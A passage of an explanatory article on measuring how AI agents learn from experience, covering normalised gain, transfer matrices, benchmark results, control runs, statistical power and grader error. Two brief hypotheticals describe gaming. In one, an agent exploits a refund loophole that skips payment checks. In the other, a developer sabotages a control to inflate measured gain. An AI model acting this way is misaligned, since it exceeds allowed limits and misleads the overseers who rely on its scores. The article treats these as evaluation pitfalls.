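If the jobs are pass-or-fail, each agent has halved its failures, so by that measure they improved equally. But out of 1,000 jobs, the weaker agent gained 400 successes from experience and the stronger one only 100. The weaker agent is still the worse choice, since it does fewer jobs correctly with experience than the stronger one does without any.

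The two results also differ in reliability. If both control scores were 0.05 too high by chance, correcting them would raise the weaker agent's normalised gain to 53% and the stronger agent's to 60%. An error in the maximum score matters even more. On the database sequence, for example, the stated maximum is 1 per question, but an agent can score at most 14/15. With that maximum, the same two agents would have normalised gains of 55% and 75%.

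Normalised gain can't exceed 100%, but it can fall far below −100%. If an agent's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 with experience, its normalised gain is −0.4 ÷ 0.2 = −200%. In an average over several sequences, that one result would cancel two gains of 100%.

### The transfer matrix

Gain compares a system with its control on each task as it comes up, so it doesn't directly measure whether the system can still do earlier tasks. Researchers who train neural networks on one task after another have an older method for measuring this. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) test the network on every task each time it finishes learning one, and record the scores in a matrix, where R(i, j) is the score on task j after the network has learned task i.

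Suppose the refund agent works first on refunds, then on exchanges and then on gift cards. The evaluator also measures the agent's scores before it has learned anything.

| | Refunds | Exchanges | Gift cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning (b) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| After refunds | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After exchanges | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After gift cards | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The average of the last row is the agent's final score, (0.45 + 0.65 + 0.80) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.63.

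Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. With T tasks, it is the average change in each earlier task's score between the moment the system learned it and the end:

backward transfer = Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)] ÷ (T − 1), for i = 1 to T − 1

= [(0.45 − 0.60) + (0.65 − 0.70)] ÷ 2 = −0.10

The agent lost 15 points on refunds and 5 on exchanges, an average loss of 10. A large negative value is catastrophic forgetting.

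Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the system has yet to learn. It compares the score just before learning each task with the untrained score b:

forward transfer = Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)] ÷ (T − 1), for i = 2 to T

= [(0.30 − 0.25) + (0.35 − 0.20)] ÷ 2 = +0.10

These averages leave out some of the matrix. Learning refunds didn't improve the agent's score on gift cards, which stayed at 0.20. The score rose to 0.35 only after the agent had also worked on exchanges. The forward transfer formula skips the gift card score measured between those two tasks.

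A poor learner can also score well on backward transfer, because a system that learns nothing has nothing to forget. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, networks learned 20 tasks in turn, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The table shows results after one pass and after five passes through each task's examples.

| Method | Final score, one pass | Backward transfer | Final score, five passes | Backward transfer |
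|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no protection | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.43 | −0.40 |
| A separate small network per task | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| EWC, which penalises forgetting | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.61 | −0.11 |
| GEM, their own method | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The separate networks can't forget, but after one pass over the data they scored only slightly higher than the single unprotected network. GEM keeps some old examples and allows only weight changes that shouldn't increase its error on them. It scored far higher, and after one pass, learning later tasks even improved its scores on earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore use transfer to choose between methods with similar final scores. The unprotected network also forgot five times as much after five passes as after one.

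The evaluator can fill in the matrix for an agent with notes by saving a copy of the agent's state after each kind of work and testing each copy on every kind. The memory-wiped control supplies the untrained scores. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends this design, along with a log of what happened between tests, such as elapsed time, new notes, rule changes and costs. It also proposes measuring retention by dividing the advantage that remains later by the advantage right after learning. In the example, the agent's advantage on refunds was 0.40 right after learning and 0.25 at the end, so it retained 62.5%. On exchanges it retained 0.40 of 0.45, or 89%. The ratio makes sense only if the agent initially learned something.

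Testing more often adds rows to the matrix and turns each column into a learning curve for one kind of work. These curves don't have the problem of the two shops, because every point on a curve comes from the same test jobs. But the testing requires many jobs. At 30 test jobs per entry, three kinds of work would take 270 jobs plus 90 for the control, and 20 kinds would take 12,000 plus 600.

The matrix also assumes that the right answers stay the same. If the shop raises its refund limit from £200 to £500 and the evaluator keeps testing refunds under the old rule, an agent that correctly revised its notes will appear to have forgotten. She should update the old tests when the rule changes and report the affected jobs separately.

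### What Continual Learning Bench found

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues reported results for twelve systems. They used five models, released between December 2025 and April 2026, and six ways of carrying experience from one task to the next:

- Plain context keeps the whole history in the context window and cuts it only if the window overflows.
- The notepad is a set of notes that the model updates at each step and sees at the next.
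- Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step.
- ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each task.
- Claude Code and Codex each hold one continuous conversation and condense it as it grows.

Each system ran all six sequences (301 tasks in total) five times, except Codex, which ran them only once because of cost. The researchers shuffled the tasks within each stage where the sequence allowed it.

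The table gives two averages over the six sequences. Normalised gain compares each system with its own control. Normalised score compares every system with the same reference, the score of GPT-5.4 in plain context with its memory wiped. A normalised score of 0 therefore means a system with all its experience did no better than GPT-5.4 without any.

| System | Normalised score (%) | Rank | Normalised gain (%) | Rank | Cost |
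|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 1 | 25.4 | 1 | $30.4 |
| Plain context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 2 | 20.1 | 4 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 3 | 23.9 | 2 | $38.6 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 4 | 20.2 | 3 | $18.3 |
| Plain context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 5 | 19.5 | 5 | $49.6 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 6= | 7.8 | 11 | $14.3 |
| Plain context, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 6= | 16.4 | 7 | $7.6 |
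| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 8 | 14.6 | 8 | $27.2 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 9 | 8.6 | 10 | $62.8 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 10 | 18.2 | 6 | $31.5 |
| Notepad, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 11 | 9.4 | 9 | $13.3 |
| Plain context, Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 12 | 6.2 | 12 | $15.2 |

On average, the best system captured about a quarter of the improvement available to it, though results varied widely between sequences. Claude Code had a normalised gain of 65% on sales forecasting and 44% on the database, but it did worse than its control on the medical sequence.

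Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats systems built to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, plain context had the highest score of the five methods, but Mem0 matched its gain at almost the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad beat plain context on both measures. There is stronger evidence that spending more on memory didn't help. ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context with the same model and had less than half the gain.

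In an August 2026 talk, Asawa shared his intuition that a model may be too confident in the notes it has already written, which makes it harder to correct them when new information arrives. The result may also depend on the length of the task sequence. The longest sequence has 120 poker hands, and he left open whether plain context would get worse over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

Huang and Ma partly checked this in October 2026 by running the same six sequences with four models, two of them new to the benchmark, and averaging five runs of each system. The table gives normalised scores.

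| Model | Plain context | Best existing memory system | RIKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3 | 14.0 (Mem0) | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.4 | 4.9 (Mem0) | 14.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 4.3 | 8.2 (ACE) | 16.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.4 | 8.4 (Mem0) | 13.0 |

Plain context beat the existing memory systems with two models, tied with one and lost with one. RIKA beat plain context with all four. RIKA differs from most memory systems in how it decides what the agent sees. If the environment's feedback directly establishes a claim, such as which column stores a price, the claim goes into the agent's notes after the next update. A broader rule goes in only once the pieces of evidence for it outnumber those against it by three.

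This suggests that the earlier systems did poorly because of the quality of their notes, not because they used notes. But Huang and Ma were testing their own design, and it didn't always lead. On the radio sequence with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RIKA scored 0.23 and plain context scored 0.52.

Their study also shows that a gain is a net figure, which combines the effects of helpful and harmful memories. They split the memories that four existing systems had built into single claims, then ran later tasks with and without each claim, five times each. Between 12% and 33% of the claims clearly lowered the scores. Mem0 had the lowest rates, at 12% to 13%, and ACE had 19% to 23%. A system with a good gain may therefore still store many claims that it would do better without. The method could also miss some harmful claims, because if two contain the same mistake, removing either one changes little.

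None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark's online leaderboard, which Asawa and colleagues maintain with the company Snorkel AI, still lists the same twelve systems, although Snorkel's pages for other benchmarks already include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the leaderboard's figures have changed since June, and the best normalised gain is now 24.1%, which Claude Code and plain context both reached with Sonnet 4.6.

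### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Two systems can have similar gains for different reasons. One may adapt quickly but start from nothing whenever conditions change, while the other may still use what it learned before the change. Asawa and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by looking at where in the sequence the gain occurs. Each sequence has stages, such as the questions before and after the database migration, or the hands against one poker opponent. On the first task of a stage, the system has only its experience from earlier stages to draw on. On later tasks, it also has feedback from the current stage.

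stability = share of tasks that open a stage × average gain on them ÷ (maximum − control's average)

plasticity = share of all other tasks × average gain on them ÷ (maximum − control's average)

Stability and plasticity always add up to the normalised gain. Suppose the refund agent does ten jobs, the shop changes its software after the fifth, and the control scores 0.4 throughout. One agent scores 0.4 on jobs 1 and 6 and 0.7 on the others, so it has to start again after the change. Its stability is 0 and its plasticity is 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 40%. A second agent does the same except that it scores 0.7 on job 6, because its old lessons still work. Its plasticity is also 40%, and its stability is 0.2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.6 = 5%.

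The second agent lost nothing at the change, yet stability makes up only 5 of its 45 points because only one of the ten jobs could measure it. The benchmark's six sequences have 20 stages in total. Six of these open a sequence, when the system has no experience yet, so only 14 of the 301 tasks, one in each remaining stage, can show whether lessons carried over. For the database, only question 21 can show this.

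With that caution, the systems seem to differ. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stability but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE, and GPT-5.4 in plain context, had almost no stability, so their gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. On the radio sequence, the paper reports a stability of 13.5% for Opus 4.7 in plain context and 9% for Codex. Only three of the 90 scans open a stage, so the formula can't give more than about 4%, and those figures must use some other scaling.

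The split also sorts failures by where they fall in the sequence, not by their cause. In one run of the medical sequence, an agent reached the fifteenth study and found that its data didn't cover 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies, but it decided that these groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival figures. Asawa and colleagues present this as a failure of plasticity, and the formula counts it as one because the fifteenth study is the third in its stage. But the agent went wrong by not using what it had learned in earlier stages. Evaluators could measure retention better by repeating old kinds of work at planned intervals, as in the transfer matrix.

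### When the control is the problem

A system's gain can grow because the system does better with experience or because its control does worse. On the database sequence, Asawa and colleagues observe that the control's score often drops to zero while the experienced system still earns some points. In plain context, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 each earned about 15.0 of the 40 points with experience. Flash's control earned 3.5 and Sonnet's 6.5, so Flash had the larger gain, 11.5 points compared with 8.5. Experience made more difference to Flash, but that doesn't mean Flash understood the database better by the end.

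Poker gives a more extreme case. In Huang and Ma's runs, MiniMax-M3 lost 0.14 big blinds per hand without memory (a big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets), while Gemini 3 Flash won 1.64. With RIKA, MiniMax-M3 won 0.62 and Gemini 0.95, so their gains were +0.76 and −0.69. A ranking by gain puts MiniMax-M3 far ahead, although Gemini still won more. But the gain also shows that Gemini's notes made it a worse player, which is not apparent from its positive score alone.

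Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad, the system that ranks tenth by score and sixth by gain, shows how much a single weak control can matter. The results for each sequence, calculated from the published totals, are:

| Sequence | Normalised score (%) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 70 | 75 |
| Radio | 23 | 23 |
| Database | 16 | 11 |
| Poker | −2 | −25 |
| Bug fixing | −7 | 8 |
| Medical | −79 | 16 |
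| Average | 3.5 | 18.2 |

Most of the difference between the averages comes from the medical sequence. The notepad system had the lowest score of all twelve there, −0.78 points, where zero means that its predictions were no better than the study's overall average. It also had the highest gain, because its control scored even lower, at −1.58. The model alone doesn't explain the control's low score, since Sonnet 4.6's control scored +0.58 in plain context and +0.81 in Claude Code. Working with an empty notepad may have lowered the score, or it may have been low by chance, as the researchers ran each control only once. Recalculating the notepad system's gains with the plain-context controls for the same model lowers its average from 18.2% to about 8%.

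A developer could also weaken a control on purpose. Suppose a refund agent gets 70 of 100 jobs right with its notes and 50 without them, for a normalised gain of 40%. The developer adds an instruction to pass the job to a human whenever the notes are empty. In the normal run this affects only the first job. In the control the notes are empty every time, so the score drops to 0 and the normalised gain rises to about 70%, even though the agent has learned nothing extra.

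Huang and Ma's design stops developers from raising the gain by making their harness worse without memory. For each model and sequence, they run one plain control five times and compare every memory system that uses the model with the average of those runs. But because these systems share a control, ranking them by gain on a sequence gives the same order as ranking them by score, so the gain doesn't distinguish a harness that helps the model learn from one that improves its performance in other ways. On the database sequence, Claude Code's gain is 13.9 points against its own control and 15.5 against the plain-context control for the same model, and this 1.6-point difference doesn't come from experience.

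It therefore makes sense to report both gains and the controls' scores. If the two gains are far apart, the harness itself is expanding or limiting what the model can do. Asawa accepts that a weak system can look good on gain because it "starts out dumb and improves", and recommends reading gain together with score and cost.

Even a sound control doesn't show what produced the gain, because an agent with notes also has more text in its context and may do more computing on each job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests also comparing the agent with a system that gets the whole history, one that searches a fixed library, and one that has the same amount of computing but no memory. If the agent with notes beats all three, the improvement probably comes from how it selects and organises its experience.

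The normalised score also depends on a control, since its fixed reference is GPT-5.4 with its memory wiped. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad now ranks sixth on the leaderboard by both score and gain. Its gain is still 18.2%, but its score has risen from 3.5% to 13.2%. A new reference for the medical sequence would explain the rise. In the June results, GPT-5.4 without memory averaged 0.050 per study on that sequence, while Huang and Ma's five runs averaged −0.007. Replacing 0.050 with −0.007 and changing nothing else would give the notepad system an average score of about 13.5%.

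## Deciding whether one system learns better than another

If one refund agent has a normalised gain of 40% and another has 35%, the first captured more of the improvement available to it. It may still not be the better learner, because a second pair of runs might reverse the order. On an ordinary benchmark, an evaluator can estimate that risk from the number of tasks. In a task sequence, what an agent learns from one task affects its performance on the next, so the same calculation can make a result look far more certain than it is.

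### Why a whole run is one observation

Suppose a refund agent writes down the correct rule after its first large refund in 80% of runs, and a wrong rule in the other 20%. It gets 90% of its next 50 jobs right with the correct rule and 30% with the wrong one, for an average of 78%. If the 50 results were independent, the standard error of one run's score would be about 5.9 percentage points. But each run ends up near either 90% or 30%, so the actual standard error is about 24.5 points.

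Lengthening the run to 500 jobs barely helps. The standard error is still about 24 points, because the agent's first note still determines most of the result. Five separate runs of 50 jobs would reduce it to about 11 points with half as many jobs in total. The evaluator should therefore judge how certain a result is by the number of runs, not the number of jobs.

Early luck had a similar effect in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, an August 2026 study by Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce. They tested two memory systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks with GPT-5-mini. Some tasks asked for the distance between two places. When the map website didn't load, the agent used the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. This occasionally produced the right answer, so the agent saved it as a strategy. The earlier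 the formula entered its memory, the more often the agent used it later. Over three runs of the 109 map tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 points with ReasoningBank.

Ye and colleagues made 24 such comparisons, covering both memory systems and twelve groups of tasks. Memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of them, reduced it in five and left it unchanged in two. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these results are better evidence that memory adds variation than of how much it adds. ReasoningBank's average improvement on the WebArena benchmark was 1.5 points, but two equally good systems would differ by at least that much in about 23% of such experiments. Measured improvement can also be nonzero without any learning. On Learn2Play Bench, Opus 5 had a measured improvement of −5.1 points with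 no memory between episodes.

### The order of the tasks

WebArena's default order starts with easy tasks. The agent without memory passed about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after task 150. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank went from 1.5 points above the memory-free agent to 4.5 points below it. A likely reason is that starting with easy tasks lets an agent record correct solutions, while failing early leads it to record guesses. In real use, requests don't arrive in order of difficulty, so the shuffled result probably better predicts how the system would perform.

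Grouping similar tasks also raises scores. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that its memory system, using the older model GPT-4o-mini, scored 44.13 with similar tasks grouped together and 39.63 with tasks in random order. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the scores were 48.02 and 44.34. Storing new records in batches of five recovered 45% to 65% of the loss from random order.

A different task order can even change which system comes first. In a preliminary test for *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four agents did the same 50 tasks from LifelongAgentBench in two orders, with three runs of each. Clin, an agent that stores rules about cause and effect, fell from first to fourth in average performance, and Agent Workflow Memory rose from second to first. Some of this may be chance, since ranks can change when scores are close. But if a benchmark had used only one of these orders, the winner would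 have depended on which one it used.

Repeating a run with tasks in a fixed order leaves out the variation caused by task order. In simulated household tasks, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 points to task order and 1.1 to randomness in the model's responses. The combined standard deviation is √(1.8² + 1.1²) ≈ 2.1 points, so runs in a single order would show only about half the real spread. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which speeds up an agent by using memory to predict its next steps, compares three task orders. Accuracy without memory varied by at most 1.6 points across orders, while one system with memory varied by 4.4. The best memory design changed with the order on some benchmarks, but on every benchmark the best design beat no memory in all three orders.

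The evaluator should test every system on the same set of several orders, so that a lucky order helps them all. Where the order is part of the test, she can shuffle within stages but keep the stages in sequence, as in Continual Learning Bench.

Three task orders may still be too few. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of retaining experience on six benchmarks, using 50 tasks from each and three shuffled orders. With GPT-5.4, the memory system A-Mem scored 50.0 ± 36.2 on Tau2, a test of customer support conversations, when it kept separate memories for each benchmark, and 76.0 ± 21.6 when all six benchmarks were mixed in one stream.

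Mixing raises A-Mem's average across the six benchmarks from 47.7 to 50.4, but this apparent benefit comes entirely from Tau2, the benchmark with the least reliable scores. Without Tau2, mixing lowers the average from 47.2 to 45.3.

Averages over many models and tasks are often steadier than individual results. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) tests whether skills saved from one task help an agent with others, and repeats the experiment on four models with the tasks reshuffled. Skills that the agent had written as text after whole tasks lowered its success rate by 1.3 points in the first run and 1.6 in the second, and skills written as code lowered it by 8.6 and 6.9. The effects for single models and benchmarks matched less closely, with a correlation of 0.71 between the two runs. The conclusion that these skills did harm on average is therefore more secure than any claim about which model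 they harmed most.

### How many runs a close comparison takes

Asawa and colleagues report a normalised gain of 25.4 ± 3.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in plain context and 20.1 ± 9.1 for GPT-5.4 in plain context. Each is an average of five runs. The ± gives a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Sonnet leads by 5.3 points. If the two sets of runs are independent, the margin on that difference is

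√(3.6² + 9.1²) ≈ 9.8

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −4.5 to 15.1 points, and the order of the two systems isn't established.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. To bring it down to 5.3 points, each system would need about

5 × (9.8 ÷ 5.3)² ≈ 17 runs

One pass through all six sequences cost $30.40 with Sonnet and $18.40 with GPT-5.4, so 17 passes with each model would cost about $830 in total. This estimate assumes that the true difference is 5.3 points, that the spread doesn't change with more runs, and that the controls' scores are exact.

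Even if all three assumptions hold, 17 runs would give the evaluator only an even chance of a clear result, because the measured difference would fall below 5.3 about half the time. For an 80% chance, she would need about 35 runs of each system, which would cost about $1,700. The published intervals also use a multiplier of 1.96, which suits large samples. Correcting for the small number of runs would widen the current margin from 9.8 to about 11 points.

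The assumption about the controls is the most doubtful. Asawa and colleagues treated the score from each single control run as exact when they calculated the intervals. If control scores vary as much between runs as scores with experience do, the margin on the difference is about 24 points, not 9.8. Control scores may vary less, since mistakes in a control run can't spread from task to task, but nobody can measure that from a single run. If they vary equally, the evaluator would need about 34 runs with experience and 34 control runs for each system to reach a margin of 5.3 points. That would cost about $3,300 if control runs cost as much as ordinary runs, but they probably cost less because the model has less history to read.

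The June paper reports a gain of 7.8 ± 3.0 for GPT-5.4 with a notepad, but the benchmark's later leaderboard lists 15.6. The cost of the run and the radio results are the same in both, which suggests that the controls or the scoring changed and the runs with experience did not. An interval that leaves out the control's uncertainty doesn't account for a change like this.

Giving more runs to the less predictable system saves money. Seven runs with Sonnet and 22 with GPT-5.4 would give the same margin of error as 17 of each, for about $620 instead of $830. Repeating only the bug-fixing and medical sequences with GPT-5.4 would be cheaper still, because they produce about 94% of the variance in its average gain but account for only $7.30 of the $18.40 cost of each run.

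Large differences take far fewer runs to establish. In one experiment in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), average accuracy was 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with raw records of correct solutions, with standard deviations of 3.6 and 3.1 points. Three runs of each would be enough to establish a 38-point difference. On many leaderboards, however, neighbouring systems are only a few points apart, so telling them apart takes more runs.

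Comparing many systems also raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists. Eleven of the twelve systems in the June results have intervals, which makes 55 possible pairs. If all eleven were equally good, a test with a 5% error rate would still show a difference in about three pairs. The evaluator should therefore choose the comparisons that matter before seeing the scores, or use a stricter test.

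### How long a sequence can be

The sequences in Continual Learning Bench have 12 to 120 tasks. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that these are shorter than the deployments people may ultimately care about, but longer sequences take more time and money and are harder for experts to check.

Suppose a refund agent handles 40 jobs a day for 125 working days, or 5,000 jobs. Sonnet's runs cost about ten cents per task, so at that rate one run would cost about $500, and 17 runs with 17 controls would cost $17,000. The cost would be far higher for a system that keeps its whole history in context, because it rereads that history as it works. Going from 50 jobs to 5,000 multiplies the number of jobs by 100 but the total reading by about 10,000, unless something shortens the history. At five minutes per job, a run would also take more than 17 days, and the evaluator couldn't split it among several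 machines because each job depends on experience from earlier ones.

Measuring retention with a full transfer matrix gets expensive even faster. Yang and colleagues instead repeat one probe task after every 6 to 12 other tasks, without letting the agent store anything from the probe. Because a single probe measures retention of only one skill, they use 50 sequences for each condition and run each five times.

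Their results also show that a short benchmark can record what agents learn but miss a later decline in performance. Eight agents using DeepSeek-V4-Flash first did five coding tasks that the researchers expected to help with the probe, then 100 more, most of which should also have helped. By the twelfth appearance of the probe, five of the eight agents did worse on it than they had after the first five tasks.

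METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reached a similar limit with single tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few very long tasks. Similarly, if a learning system is still improving at the end of 120 tasks, an evaluator knows that it can learn for at least that long but can't tell whether it would level off at task 200 or task 2,000.

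A reasonable compromise is to compare systems on many short runs and use a few long ones to check whether the leaders stay ahead. Two or three long runs can reveal a collapse in performance, though they are too few to establish a small difference between systems.

### When the grader is wrong

More runs can't correct a grader's bias. Suppose an automatic grader fails 5% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. A system that is right 60% of the time would score 61%, and one that is right 50% of the time would score 52.5%. The ten-point difference shrinks to 8.5 points, so the evaluator would need about 38% more runs to detect it. The same errors would shrink a gain by the same proportion, provided the grader's error rates are the same for the system and its control.

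Graders often accept some kinds of wrong answers more readily than others. Suppose two systems are each right 70% of the time, but one makes only specific errors and the other gives only vague wrong answers. If the judge accepted these errors at the rates found in Penfield Labs' audit of LoCoMo, the first system would score about 73% and the second about 89%. Memory alone could make a system's wrong answers vaguer, for example if its summaries keep the topic of an old conversation but lose the details. The vaguer answers might then raise the system's score and make it appear to gain from experience.

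Small error rates can also add up within a task. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the grader agrees with people on 96.86% of single items. If its disagreements were independent, it would agree with people on all 27 items in about 42% of levels (0.9686²⁷ ≈ 0.42). The real figure should be higher, because disagreements probably cluster on a few difficult items.

Grading errors do more damage when the agent learns from its grades. In one WebArena task, a user says he has jaw bruxism (teeth grinding) and asks for something that could help. The benchmark expects the agent to find a product such as a mouth guard on a shopping site, but the agent advised him to see a dentist or doctor. After the benchmark marked this as a failure, the agent saved a lesson about gathering a patient's details before giving medical guidance, which doesn't help with shopping tasks. Ye and colleagues also found that the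 benchmark's grader sometimes rejected correct work because of bugs, and the agent drew false lessons as a result. They used the benchmark's own result as feedback because they considered a language model's judgements too noisy, but they don't report an error rate for either.

An evaluator should measure the grader's errors on her own tasks. If people check 200 results and find ten grading errors, the error rate is 5%, plus or minus about three points. She should measure this separately for each system and its control, and for passes and failures. She should also record the feedback each agent received, so she can trace a bad lesson to a bad grade.

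### Whether different abilities can be added together

Suppose the evaluator has reliable scores for two refund agents on three abilities, each on a scale from 0 to 1. She can combine each agent's scores into one index by giving each ability a weight.

| Agent | Acquisition | Retention | Transfer | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
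| B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Agent B leads when the three abilities have equal weights, and agent A leads when acquisition counts for 60%. If the other two abilities share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when acquisition's weight reaches about 43%. Which agent is better depends on what the user needs, so more runs wouldn't settle it.

Equal weights are also a choice, as the results for the two leading systems in Continual Learning Bench show. These are their normalised gains, calculated from the published totals:

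| Sequence | Tasks | Sonnet 4.6, plain context (%) | GPT-5.4, plain context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12 | 71 | 57 |
| Bug fixing | 19 | 23 | 7 |
| Medical | 20 | 7 | −2 |
| Database | 40 | 25 | 24 |
| Radio | 90 | 24 | 38 |
| Poker | 120 | 3 | −4 |
| Average, equal weight per sequence | | 25.4 | 20.1 |
| Average, equal weight per task | | 16.4 | 15.6 |

Sonnet's lead falls from 5.3 points to 0.8 if every task counts equally. Both averages are valid, but on this evidence a company that mostly monitors radio signals should prefer GPT-5.4, and one that forecasts sales should prefer Sonnet.

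Weights also affect the reliability of an index. Li and colleagues give the five hardest games in Learn2Play Bench triple weight. With that weighting, the average of 20 equally noisy games would be about as reliable as an unweighted average of 15.

A single index suits a buyer who has to choose one system and knows what the work will involve. She can weight each ability by how often the work requires it and how serious a failure would be. If she is unsure of the weights, she should report the range over which the same system wins. The weights don't affect which system wins if one is better on every measure. Claude Code beat the OpenCode harness on all four of Learn2Play Bench's measures when both used Opus 5, so it would win with any positive weights. An index can also track one product over time, as long as the weights stay the same.

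A profile, which reports each score separately, is more useful than a single ranking to a developer who wants to know what to fix, or to a buyer whose needs differ from those of the benchmark's designers. On coding tasks in *PATH-Bench* where most earlier tasks were likely to mislead, the memory system HippoRAG-v2 had the best forward transfer, at 7.03 points, ahead of AutoSkill at 6.73. But it also lost 16.15 points to forgetting, about twice AutoSkill's 7.90. On tool-use tasks, AutoSkill performed slightly worse on average than the same model without memory, and Clin did best. No agent led on any measure in both kinds of work. A single ranking would have hidden these differences, although a profile leaves the buyer to decide how much each weakness matters.

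Minimum thresholds are useful for deciding whether to deploy a system at all. An agent that pays 22 customers twice after an interruption isn't acceptable, even if it learns new refund rules quickly enough to score high on acquisition. If the shop requires at least 0.4 on each ability, A fails on retention and B passes. But thresholds don't measure how far a system exceeds them, so they can't rank the systems that pass.

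They are also sensitive to noise near the threshold. B scored exactly 0.4 on both acquisition and transfer. If those are its true scores and the measurement errors are independent, B would meet both thresholds in only about one repeat in four. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance whether the measured score or the lower end of its interval must reach the threshold. For payments, it makes sense to use the lower end, even though this stricter rule will reject some adequate systems until enough runs have narrowed their intervals.

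## When tasks are too narrow to show general progress

Suppose that after enough runs, the evaluator is confident that the refund agent has a normalised gain of 40%. She knows that it learns from experience on these jobs at this shop. The owner then asks whether it would also learn to deal with suppliers, and a journalist asks whether AI has become better at learning. The evaluator can use her result to answer them only if the tasks represent the other work and the agent improved in a way that would also help it elsewhere.

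The gain can be high even when neither is true. The agent might discover that the software skips every check on refunds marked "goodwill". It could then complete the whole sequence using one note about this, without learning the shop's other rules. Its developer might have trained it on thousands of simulated shops with hidden payment limits, which would teach it what to look for at a refund desk but not in a warehouse. Or the agent might get immediate feedback on whether each attempt worked. An agent that relies on such feedback would stop learning in a job where nobody comments on its work for a month.

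Two benchmarks from July 2026 show how much the choice of tasks matters. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a board game up to 30 times without improving. In the other, the same two models' average scores rose throughout 12 hours of work on 134 tasks. The researchers behind the second benchmark concluded that the learning speed of leading models doubles about every three months.

### Thirty games without improvement

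Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham (2026) explain that they wanted a long game that could be played as text and was obscure enough that models wouldn't know it from training. The benchmark covers the first five in-game days, which take a person two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

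The agent gets the rulebook, a card database and a map, and can write notes. It plays 10 or 30 games and is told that only the last fifth count. None of the three models tested, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, improved over 30 games, and all stayed far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player reached. They did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

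Much of the shortfall came from the rule on "fatigue". Obstacles and hostile animals cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. A player who prevents fatigue therefore gets more rounds to pursue objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
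| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also explored too little. Before each game, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Three main choices give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 types of deck. An agent with 24 practice games could have tried most of them, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games, and some never used another. Newer models weren't better at this. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. An agent that always plays the same deck can't find out that another is better, so even a perfect memory would have had little to store.

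### The strategy guide and its correction

Ou and Burnham also ran a version of the planted-notes test, giving the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which they considered modest because it "essentially hands models the answer key". If they are right, the models were poor at using lessons as well as finding them.

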